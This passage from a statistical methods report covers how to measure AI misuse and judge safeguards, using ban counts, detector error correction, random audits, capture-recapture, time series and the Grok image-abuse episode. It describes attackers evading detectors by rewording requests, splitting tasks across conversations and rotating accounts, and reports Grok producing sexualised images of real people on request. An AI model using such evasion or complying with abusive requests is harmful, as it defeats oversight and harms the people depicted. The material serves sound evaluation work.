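| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans fell by 37% in early 2025, then doubled, then rose nearly eightfold, but these changes may not reflect changes in misuse, because the stated grounds for a ban also changed. For the first two periods, Anthropic named only violations of its Usage Policy. Since January 2026 it has also listed violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. It had revised the regional rules the previous autumn. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic objected that companies from restricted countries were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. An account can therefore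 be banned because of where its owner is based, without any misuse. Anthropic may already have been banning accounts on these grounds before it listed them, and outsiders can't subtract the regional bans because it doesn't break bans down by ground.

At least six explanations fit the jump to 11.4 million, alone or together:

- more customers, and so more accounts of every kind (revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026))
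- more attackers
- more accounts per attacker, including replacements for banned ones
- detectors that catch more, or that cover more of the service
- wider grounds for a ban, or a lower threshold of proof
- more mistaken bans

The number of mistaken bans is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million. The lower figure is the number of bans overturned on appeal, which is 0.4% of the total. The higher figure is roughly how many bans would be mistakes if the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did. People with a good case have the most reason to appeal, but many of them won't bother. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%, which could mean that banning became less careful or that reviewers became more generous.

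Enforcement can also lag far behind detection. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that customers it had identified as breaking its policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that stricter enforcement might slow its growth. If some of those customers still had access, as they presumably did, Anthropic could ban many more accounts without detecting anyone new.

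The figures for the second half of 2026 will be even harder to compare with earlier ones because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, partway through the period. The policy lets the company act on suspected violations. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it also adds a ban on networks of fake websites built to sway AI answers, but drops a blanket ban on personalised targeting of voters.

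Anthropic's child-safety figures are more informative because the latest ones are broken down by detector. For early 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content, all found by hash-matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The count rose to 5,005 in the next half-year, when the company first listed classifiers alongside hash-matching. Of the 15,079 reports in early 2026, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from the classifier for new material, so a new detector can't explain most of the rise since early 2025. Some of the rise may come from a change of unit, since Anthropic went from counting pieces of content to counting reports. A similar breakdown of bans, by detector and by reason for the ban, would rule out some of the six explanations above.

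### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of true misuse that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless use that it leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are misuse, whether or not anyone detects them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that every flag is either correct or false:

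flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A hypothetical service has a million conversations a month and a detector with a specificity of 99.8%. In January the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and flags 0.50% of conversations. By June attackers have learned to word their requests less conspicuously, so sensitivity has dropped to 40% and the detector flags 0.35% of conversations.

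January: (0.0050 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.0030 / 0.798 = 0.38%

June: (0.0035 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.0015 / 0.398 = 0.38%

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that are misuse | 3,760 | 3,770 |
| Misuse flagged | 3,010 | 1,510 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 1,990 | 1,990 |
| Total flags | 5,000 | 3,500 |

Flags fell by 30%, but misuse didn't fall. A provider that had launched a new safeguard in March could easily have credited that safeguard with the drop in flags.

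The correction makes the estimate worse if the evaluator uses old accuracy figures. With January's sensitivity of 80%, June's flags imply a prevalence of 0.19%, so misuse seems to have halved. The uncorrected flags were closer to the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration (a set of cases with known answers) depends on the detector's accuracy staying the same. Attackers are trying to change that accuracy, so the evaluator has to measure sensitivity again in every period.

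Specificity matters even more when misuse is rare. January's prevalence was 0.25% if the true specificity was 99.7%, but 0.50% if it was 99.9%, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points in specificity doubles the estimate. Measuring specificity to within ±0.05 points takes about 31,000 harmless conversations with reliable labels. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, had a much easier task because flaws were common. Its detector flagged 26.1% of add-ons, and the correction moved this only to 26.5%, even though specificity was 94.2%. If 0.4% of conversations were misuse, a detector with the same accuracy would flag about 6% of all conversations, and about 95% of its flags would be false.

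The formula fails when the flagged share is smaller than the false-positive rate (1 − specificity), because the estimate is then negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which doesn't mean there is no misuse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that flagged only about a fifth of the defects in another AI system's work. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover an estimate from that result. A detector also produces no flags when it isn't running. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so the absence of filter flags from that traffic is no evidence about misuse.

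One way around the problem is to apply the correction only where misuse is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, which had a prevalence of around one in a thousand, and corrected only within the reports that a first search had picked out. This works for police reports because officers have no reason to avoid the search terms. Attackers have a reason to evade the first search, and those who succeed end up in the traffic that this method leaves out.

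Prevalence also depends on the amount of harmless traffic. If a service's harmless traffic grows tenfold while misuse stays the same, prevalence falls by about 90%, but not because of any safeguard. The evaluator should therefore multiply prevalence by total traffic to get the number of misuse conversations, and record which of them gave the attacker what they wanted, since the outcome of interest is successful misuse.

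### A random audit that ignores the detector

An evaluator can't estimate a detector's sensitivity from the detector's own flags, because they don't include the misuse it missed. The evaluator needs a random sample of all traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public description of such an audit. In it, the image-sharing service Pinterest estimates every day what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy.

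A plain random sample wastes most of its labels. Among 10,000 random conversations at a prevalence of 0.38%, only about 38 would be misuse, and the estimate would have a margin of error of about a third either way. An audit of that size each month would probably miss a real fall of 30%. Dobi and colleagues therefore sample suspicious items more often. Leaving aside the number of views, an item's chance of selection is proportional to

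(risk score)^γ + ε

where γ sets how strongly the sample favours high scores and ε is a small positive number that gives every item some chance. They then divide each sampled item by its chance of selection, which removes the distortion. The risk score comes from the same models that enforce the rules, but it affects only how often auditors look at an item and never counts as a verdict.

In a simplified version for an AI service, 20,000 of a million conversations have high risk scores. Auditors read 2,000 of these, so each stands for 10, and 2,000 of the other 980,000, so each stands for 490. They find 180 cases of misuse in the high-risk group and 4 in the rest:

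180 × 10 + 4 × 490 = 1,800 + 1,960 = 3,760

Four conversations account for more than half of the estimate, and one more or one fewer would change the total by 490. Attackers who learn to look harmless move from the group where each case counts for 10 to the low-risk group, where each counts for 490. The estimate stays unbiased but becomes much less precise. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, a severe loss of accuracy in the risk score left the estimate almost unbiased but widened its interval by 63%. They also found that setting γ to 4 gave an interval 2.9 times as wide as setting it to 1. A provider that expects attackers to adapt should use a larger share of its labels on low-risk traffic than would be efficient if they didn't. With 10,000 low-risk conversations labeled instead of 2,000, each case would count for only 98.

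The labels need checking. Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, has people label a random part of it, and re-tests the model on fresh sets of expert-labelled examples. The human labels should be collected again in every period, because a set from last winter measures how well a detector handles the methods attackers used then. But if an attacker's cover story fools the human reader as well as the detector, the audit records the conversation as harmless, so the estimate covers only the misuse that people can recognise.

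Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. A provider could run a smaller audit once a month, mainly to update its estimates of the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and use those estimates to correct the daily flag counts.

### Scoring the same traffic with more than one detector

Providers update their detectors often, and each update changes the measuring instrument. Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *When AI Generates Covariates*, propose a strict rule for variables that an AI system extracts from text: a new model or a new set of instructions produces a new variable, and analysts shouldn't treat it as a continuation of the old one. For flag counts, this means running one fixed detector over the stored traffic of all periods, and running several versions over new traffic. Suppose the provider replaced its detector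 at the start of June:

| Share flagged | May traffic | June traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 0.50% | 0.35% |
| New detector | 0.55% | 0.55% |

The figure on the provider's dashboard would have risen from 0.50% to 0.55%, an apparent increase of 10%. Measured misuse fell by 30% with the old detector alone and did not change with the new one. The most likely explanation is that attackers moved to methods that only the new detector can detect.

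Comparing old and new traffic with the new detector can still mislead, because the detector may work better on the old data. If its developers trained it on attacks from May, it will catch a larger share of the misuse in May's traffic than in June's, and a real rise in misuse could look like no change. Recent human labels are the only check on this. Pinterest also scores its data with both versions whenever it replaces its risk model. Dobi and colleagues expect the two resulting estimates to agree, because Pinterest uses the score only to guide sampling.

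### Estimating what two sources both missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two lists of people. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses the basic formula

N = (N_A × N_B) / N_AB

where N_A and N_B are the numbers on each list and N_AB is the number on both. If a provider's classifier finds 600 operators, reports from users and outside researchers find 200, and 60 are on both lists, the classifier has found 30% of those in the reports. If it has also found 30% of all operators, there are 600 / 0.3 = 2,000. Many providers have two such sources. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, for example, describes both proactive detection and user reports.

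The formula assumes that the lists are independent, the analyst matches entries correctly, everyone is equally likely to appear on a given list, and nobody joins or leaves the population. Attackers differ widely in how likely they are to appear. Suppose there are 1,000 careless operators and 1,000 skilled ones. The classifier finds 50% of the careless operators and 5% of the skilled ones, while reports find 20% and 2%, and the two sources are independent within each group.

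| | Classifier | Reports | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 careless operators | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 skilled operators | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 550 | 220 | 101 |

The estimate is 550 × 220 / 101, or about 1,200, when the true number is 2,000. It is too low because the same careless operators appear on both lists, which makes the overlap large and the classifier seem to catch a larger share of operators than it does. If 500 of the careless operators then learn to hide as well as the skilled ones, the estimate falls to about 820, although there are still 2,000 operators. Better hiding can therefore look like less misuse with this method, just as it can with a count of flags.

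*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) had the same problem with two text classifiers. One flagged 49 markets and the other flagged 56, including 30 that both flagged. A version of the formula adjusted for small samples gave an estimated total of about 91. Because the two classifiers probably tended to miss the same markets, the paper uses this estimate as a diagnostic and not as a total.

A third source helps because it lets the analyst estimate how far two of the lists depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. Estimates from three sources can still be wrong, however. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. When two of the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that were invisible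 to the third, the 95% interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The intervals were barely wider than before, so an analyst would have seen no sign of the error.

Estimates can also be too high. If the provider bans an operator as soon as the classifier finds them, nobody can report them later, and the overlap between the two sources shrinks. The overlap also shrinks when the sources catch different accounts of the same operator and the analyst fails to link them. The provider can avoid the first problem by delaying bans for a short study period or by applying both sources to the same stored traffic. If the provider has dealt with both problems, capture-recapture gives a reasonable lower limit on the number of attackers, but a fall in that limit is only weak evidence that misuse has fallen.

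### Misuse split across conversations and accounts

An attacker can divide a harmful task into parts that each look ordinary. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors which judge each prompt separately are much worse at catching such requests than at catching jailbreaks. Detectors that follow a user's activity over time did better, but attackers can rotate accounts to escape them.

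Splitting a task across conversations also defeats an audit that reads each conversation on its own. The auditor sees one harmless part and labels it harmless, so the label meant to correct the detector repeats its error. And if auditors read one conversation in a thousand, an episode spread over 20 conversations has about a 2% chance of appearing in the sample, and almost no chance of having two of its conversations sampled.

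The remedy is to sample accounts, or groups of accounts that seem to belong together, and read everything they did over several weeks. The three distillation campaigns that Anthropic described involved more than 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account, and many of those exchanges would look ordinary on their own. The same misuse can also be counted as three organisations, so the choice of unit greatly changes the total. An operator with 100 accounts is about 100 times as likely to enter a random sample of accounts as an operator with one, so an estimate of the number of operators has to weight each sampled account by one over the size of its group. Accounts that the provider has failed to link will still count as separate attackers.

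### What 832 banned accounts can show

Studies of banned accounts give the most detailed picture of real misuse, but they include only attackers the provider caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed the 832 accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the attacker posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

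An attacker was among the 832 only if an automated safeguard or an investigator detected them, Anthropic banned them, and analysts had enough detail to classify their techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) calls the accounts "just a subset" of those it banned in that year. A change at any of these stages can change the result. Suppose there were always 500 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers, and Anthropic always caught 40% of the low-risk ones. If it caught 20% of the higher-risk attackers in the first half of the year and 51% in the second, their share of the sample would also rise from 33% (100 of 300) to 56% (255 of 455), even though the attackers had not changed.

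Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase, but argue that attackers also changed their behaviour, asking more often for help with work inside networks they had already entered. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts on a compromised system, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. This partly supports their view, but better detection of intruders inside networks would produce the same pattern. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, which makes it less likely that analysts had started to record more detail.

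The risk score also draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so updating them could change both which attackers enter the sample and how they score. Anthropic has since used the study's findings to improve its detection of high-risk attackers, so a repeat of the study would probably find a larger share of them even if nothing else had changed. Scoring both years with the same version of the classifiers would remove part of this problem. A random audit would help with the rest by showing which kinds of attacker the bans miss.

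The study is good evidence of what attackers have done with Claude. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malware and 54 used it to move through a network they had broken into. The study selected accounts for their level of detail and gives no total, so it can't establish that the number of attackers is growing, although it lists this as a finding.

### The privacy cost of looking

A random audit requires a person or program to read conversations that nobody has reason to suspect. In the example with 4,000 conversations, if each came from a different person, auditors read the conversations of 3,816 people who had done nothing wrong. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, so this is more intrusive than Pinterest's audit of images that users have posted for others to see.

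Governments can also obtain stored conversations. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two legal demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and handed over data in both cases. These numbers are small, but audits give providers a reason to keep more conversations, which increases the amount they could hand over.

Some protections place little burden on the evaluator. Dobi and colleagues limit who can see the samples and how long Pinterest keeps them, withhold user identities from their labelling model, and never use audit labels to punish anyone. Keeping audits separate from enforcement also helps the measurement, because a ban that results from an audit changes the population under study. An AI provider may find this rule hard to follow if an auditor comes across plans for an attack, so it should decide on exceptions beforehand.

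Other protections make the estimate worse. Deleting the text after a month prevents the provider from rescoring it with next year's detector. Removing identities prevents the provider from linking one operator's accounts, and linking is the only way to find misuse that an attacker has split between accounts. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small random sample for longer under strict access rules, delete the rest on the usual schedule, and replace account names with codes that still allow linking. In the example, 4,000 conversations are 0.4% of the month's traffic. A provider that finds this too intrusive can still publish its ban counts, but it will not know whether a drop in bans means less misuse.

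## Compare misuse before and after the change

When a provider launches a safeguard for everyone on the same day, the only direct record of misuse without it comes from before the launch. Subtracting one month's count from another's is misleading if misuse was already rising or falling. In an interrupted time series, the evaluator instead estimates the trend from many periods before the launch, extends it past the launch as the counterfactual, and compares it with what happened. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate the method on Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. From 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, they estimated that admissions fell by 11% when the ban began.

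### The segmented regression

The standard model is a straight line that can jump and change slope on the launch date:

Y_t = b0 + b1 t + b2 D_t + b3 (t − T0) D_t + e_t

Y_t is the amount of misuse in month t, T0 is the month when the safeguard starts, and D_t is 0 before T0 and 1 from then on. The other terms are:

- b0, the level of misuse at the start of the series
- b1, the monthly change in misuse before the launch
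- b2, the jump at launch, measured from where the old trend would have been in that month
- b3, the change in slope after the launch
- e_t, the part of month t's count that the line doesn't explain

The estimated period effect in month t is therefore b2 + b3 (t − T0). If a safeguard works at first but its effect then fades, b2 is negative and b3 is positive.

Subtracting T0 from t matters for interpreting b2. The tutorial originally multiplied D_t by t alone, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected the equation in 2020 because readers could misinterpret the coefficients. Both versions fit the same line, but if the four-month filter example had twelve months of data before the launch, the uncorrected version would give a b2 of about −2,545. A reader could take this to mean that the filter had prevented two and a half times as many episodes as there were.

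### Why serial correlation matters

Ordinary regression treats each month's error as independent of the last. Misuse counts rarely behave like that. A jailbreak that somebody posts late in March may still work in April, and a busy group of operators may stay for half a year, so a month with unusually high misuse tends to follow another. The simplest description of this is

e_t = ρ e_{t−1} + w_t

where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring errors and w_t is fresh random noise. With ρ = 0.5, the average of 24 months is only about as precise as the average of eight independent months. An evaluator who ignores this will report a standard error that is much too small, and may mistake an ordinary run of quiet months for an effect.

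Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, list the usual corrections for serial correlation. The Newey-West method keeps the estimated coefficients and adjusts their standard errors, while the Prais-Winsten method first transforms the data to remove the correlation, then estimates the coefficients. These corrections are only partly effective. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, tested six methods on simulated series of 6 to 100 points. All six estimated b2 and b3 correctly on average, but the confidence intervals were generally too narrow, and the usual test for serial correlation worked poorly except in long series with strong correlation.

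The choice of statistical method can also change the conclusion. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed 190 published series. Any two methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4% to 25% of cases, depending on the pair. An evaluator should therefore choose the method before seeing the results.

The length of the series limits what any method can detect. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) simulated series whose random noise was about a tenth of the starting level. With an autocorrelation of ρ = 0.5 and 20 periods, the level had to change by 30% for the analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Series of ten periods gave unreliable results throughout.

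### Extrapolating a fading effect

In the filter example, misuse without the filter is 1,000 episodes every month, so b0 is 1,000 and b1 is zero. A line fitted to the four monthly effects starts at −790 (b2) and moves 135 closer to zero each month (b3).

Exponential decay fits the same four months just as well. If the effect starts at −800 and halves every three months, it is

effect in month m = −800 × 0.5^((m − 1)/3)

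where m counts months from the launch, starting at one.

| Month | Effect in the example | Straight line | Three-month half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −800 | −790 | −800 |
| 2 | −650 | −655 | −635 |
| 3 | −500 | −520 | −504 |
| 4 | −400 | −385 | −400 |
| 5 | not yet observed | −250 | −317 |
| 6 | not yet observed | −115 | −252 |
| 7 | not yet observed | +20 | −200 |

By month seven, the filter either does nothing or still prevents 200 episodes a month. A provider might reasonably drop it in the first case and keep it in the second. The four observed points can't show which is true, because the two curves never differ by more than 20 episodes in those months. Even if episodes were independent, a monthly count of 350 would typically vary by about 19 through chance alone.

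The two curves describe different ways attackers might adapt. Under exponential decay, attackers each month find a way around about a fifth of what the filter still blocks, so the monthly gain shrinks as the filter blocks less. Under the straight line, they get an extra 135 episodes through each month, however little the filter still blocks. Taken literally, the line implies that the filter causes misuse from month seven onwards. Neither curve allows for a jailbreak that ends the effect overnight, or for a group of beginners who never learn to get around the filter and so keep the effect from reaching zero.

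Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend using what is known about how the intervention works to choose the shape of the effect in advance, because picking whichever shape fits best makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. If nobody knows enough to choose, the evaluator can report both forecasts and wait. By month six the forecasts differ by 137 episodes, which should be enough to tell them apart if the counterfactual is really 1,000.

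In practice the counterfactual is also an estimate, and its error grows the further it extends past the data. Suppose the evaluator fits a line to twelve months of counts from before the launch and gets the slope wrong by 10 episodes a month. The line is about right in the middle of those twelve months, but by the filter's seventh month it is off by 125 episodes, more than half the gap between the two forecasts.

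### Grok's image editing on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok has a public account there, and when users ask it to alter a photo, it can post the result in the same thread. According to The Independent, users got a feature for altering real photos on 29 December 2025. Two days later Musk posted an image of himself in a bikini, made with Grok. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress people, including children, in photographs.

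Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. On 9 January X limited image generation through the account to paying users. *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that on 14 January X announced technical measures to stop all users, including paying ones, from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

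Several groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to classify 525,000 images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of posts (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). The non-profit AI Forensics looked at two periods, and its *Grok Unleashed Updated* gives the only published comparison that uses the same measure before and after image generation was limited to paying users.

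The largest later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), collected about 2 million conversations by repeatedly sampling the newest replies on Grok's page between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of these, and the pictures were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as abusive, and a person who checked them all confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those with available pictures. Excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%. Abuse continued throughout the five weeks, with a daily share that was usually a few per cent and once rose slightly above 6%.

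| Source | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | About 50% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Oh | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
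| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations where a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% |

Neither the 93% reduction from 41% to 3% nor the 96% reduction from 85% to 3% is an estimate of what the restrictions achieved.

The January figures differ by a factor of two because the groups defined and sampled sexual images differently. Fontana and colleagues used a narrower definition than any of those groups, counted conversations rather than images, and required an explicit request from the user. Some abusive images had probably disappeared before they could check them. If all 1,436 conversations with missing images were abusive, the share of abusive conversations would be 5.8%. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions, and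 they say they can't tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

The denominator changed as well. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the limit to paying users and nearly all of them afterwards. Suppose Grok made 100,000 images a day, and that 20% of verified users' images and 60% of everyone else's were abusive. The overall share would be 51%. Removing the unverified users would cut the share to 20%, a fall of about 61%, but it would cut the number of abusive images from 51,200 to 4,400, a fall of 91%. If verified users' images were abusive more often than everyone else's, the share would rise even as the number fell. Requests that Grok refused are also missing from the conversations that Fontana and colleagues analysed, because they left no image. Their data therefore can't show whether users had stopped asking for abusive images or Grok had started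 refusing to make them.

Public attention would also have faded without a safeguard. Conger and colleagues report that the limit to paying users greatly reduced the number of images, but the size of that effect depends on how long the craze would have lasted without it. If the growth of the previous nine days had continued, Grok would have posted about 62 million images in the next nine. If output had stayed level, it would have posted 4.4 million, and if output had returned to its December level, about 310,000. A regression on data from a single surge can't show which of these figures is right. Providers often act when misuse is at its peak, and it is then likely to fall whatever they do.

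Several measures also overlapped. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the British research group CIR, notes that X publicly promised action against illegal content on 4 January and that Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok. Regulators in several other countries opened investigations. The share of images showing people in minimal attire had already fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, when X announced its technical restriction. Unless X had switched the restriction on earlier, most of that fall must have had other causes. Attackers were also adapting during this period. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were already using.

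The later study does establish that abuse continued after both restrictions. That finding may be all a regulator needs to decide whether X has done enough, since it describes misuse with the safeguards in place and requires no counterfactual.

To estimate an effect, an evaluator would have needed records that only X and xAI hold:

- all image requests to Grok's account from autumn 2025 to spring 2026, including refused ones
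- a random sample from each day, labelled under one definition
- whether each user was paying, both before and after the limit
- the exact time when each restriction took effect, including any that X didn't announce

X turned down a request for data on Grok from Fontana and colleagues in late 2025. Even complete records would have given the regression too little data from before the restriction, because the editing feature was only eleven days old when X restricted it. But they would have shown how requests from paying users changed between 9 and 13 January. The limit didn't apply to those users, so a fall in their requests would have suggested that interest was fading.

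### Police takedowns of DDoS-for-hire sites

A case from outside AI shows how a longer series can help. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock opponents out of online games. On 14 December 2022, police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. They seized 13 more addresses on 5 May 2023.

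*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the seizures with weekly attack counts from July 2021 to June 2023, including about 76 weeks before the first seizures. The counts came from four sources that cover different parts of the problem. Two of them, Hopscotch and AmpPot, are networks of decoy machines that attackers try to use in their attacks. The other two are alerts that Netscout, a security company, collects from its customers, and the attack totals that many booters publish. Netscout's data also separate attacks that use UDP, the type of internet traffic most associated with booters, from those that use TCP.

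Their regression includes a trend, a term for each time of year and a temporary change in level after each round of seizures. It models the logarithm of the expected count, so a coefficient of b means the expected count changes by a proportion of e^b − 1. For example, the Hopscotch coefficient for December 2022 is −0.499, which is a fall of 39%. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

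| Data | December 2022 seizures | May 2023 seizures | Christmas 2021, no seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | −39%* | +27% | −37%* |
| AmpPot | −43%* | −33% | +24% |
| Netscout, UDP | −16%* | +3% | −18%* |
| Netscout, TCP | −1% | +3% | −20%* |
| Booters' own totals | −13%* | 0% | −9% |

Vu and colleagues conclude that the December seizures reduced attacks by 20–40% for about six weeks at most, and that the May seizures had little effect. The evidence for the duration is stronger than the evidence for the percentages. For the December seizures, the 95% interval in the Hopscotch dataset is a reduction of 3% to 62%. For the May seizures, the interval in the AmpPot dataset runs from a 58% fall to a 9% rise, so a large effect remains possible in that dataset.

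The apparent recovery time depended on the measure used. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May returned, typically within two days. The sites that reappeared after December attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals had, yet attacks were back to their earlier level by February, probably because new booters replaced much of the lost capacity. An evaluator would have reported a large, lasting success based only on visits to seized and reopened sites, or failure within days based only on the number of sites that reopened.

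The takedowns also show why the assumed shape of the effect matters. Suppose attacks fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal for the remaining 22 weeks of the study. A model in which the effect fades in a straight line would estimate an initial drop of 28% and an effect that lasts until week 20. A model with a temporary drop fits much better, but Vu and colleagues chose the drop's start and end partly by testing which dates fitted the data. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise against this practice, which probably makes the December result look somewhat more certain than it is.

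### Placebo dates, unaffected outcomes and a log of changes

Vu and colleagues also looked at Christmas 2021, when nobody seized any booters, to check whether the holidays alone could produce a similar fall. In the Hopscotch data, attacks fell by 37% that Christmas and by 39% after the seizures. In Netscout's UDP data, they fell slightly more without seizures than with them. These results suggest that the holidays can cause such a fall by themselves, although attacks in the AmpPot data rose at Christmas 2021. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures contributed, partly because Netscout's UDP attacks reached their lowest level in the winter of the seizures, but they treat their estimate as an upper bound. Their data contain only one Christmas without a takedown, and several more would have made the comparison much stronger.

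A placebo date, such as Christmas 2021, is a date when the provider changed nothing but the evaluator analyzes the data as if a safeguard had launched. An evaluator with a long data series can test every suitable date before the real launch and see how often the analysis finds an effect as large as the one it found for the launch. If 20 of 90 placebo dates produce an effect that large, the launch result is weak evidence that the safeguard worked. The placebo dates should share whatever made the launch date unusual. If the provider introduced the safeguard during a surge in misuse, the best placebo dates are the peaks of earlier surges when the provider did nothing.

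Another check is to run the same analysis on an outcome that the safeguard shouldn't affect. Netscout's TCP attacks partly serve this purpose because booters account for a smaller share of them. These attacks fell from about 300,000 a week to 240,000 after the December seizures, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed a 20% reduction to the seizures. The regression attributes only a 1% reduction to them. The check isn't perfect, because some booters do sell TCP attacks. For a filter on sexual images, a provider could use the number of harmless image edits, which would also fall if people were losing interest in the feature. Other kinds of misuse are riskier as a check, because attackers whom the filter stops may switch to them, which would make the filter look more effective than it is.

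Neither check can rule out an event that coincided with the launch and affected only the misuse in question, so the evaluator also needs a log of everything else that changed. The seizures came with arrests in the United States and Britain, fake booters run by British police, and advertisements warning people who searched for booters. A major directory of booters also closed soon afterwards. The estimates therefore measure the effect of the whole campaign and its aftermath, not of the seizures alone.

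An AI provider's log should include at least:

- new models, features and prices
- updates to filters and to the detectors that measure misuse
- rounds of bans, and changes to the rules behind them
- outages and gaps in the data
- press coverage, new laws and investigations
- jailbreaks in circulation, and new restrictions or models at other companies

Each log entry needs a date and a note of which users the change affected. Staff should write it when the change happens, because people who reconstruct events later tend to remember the ones that suit the result. If two changes in the same week affected the same users, the evaluator should report their combined effect, since a before-and-after comparison cannot separate them.

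## Compare with users or places that lack the safeguard

An event that coincides with a safeguard's launch distorts a before-and-after comparison, but it often affects users without the safeguard too. If a provider turns on a filter in only one region, a second region shows roughly what would have happened without the filter. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the second region from the change in the filtered region.

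Suppose monthly misuse falls from 1,000 episodes to 500 in the region with the filter, and from 800 to 700 in the region without it. Then

effect = (500 − 1,000) − (700 − 800) = −400

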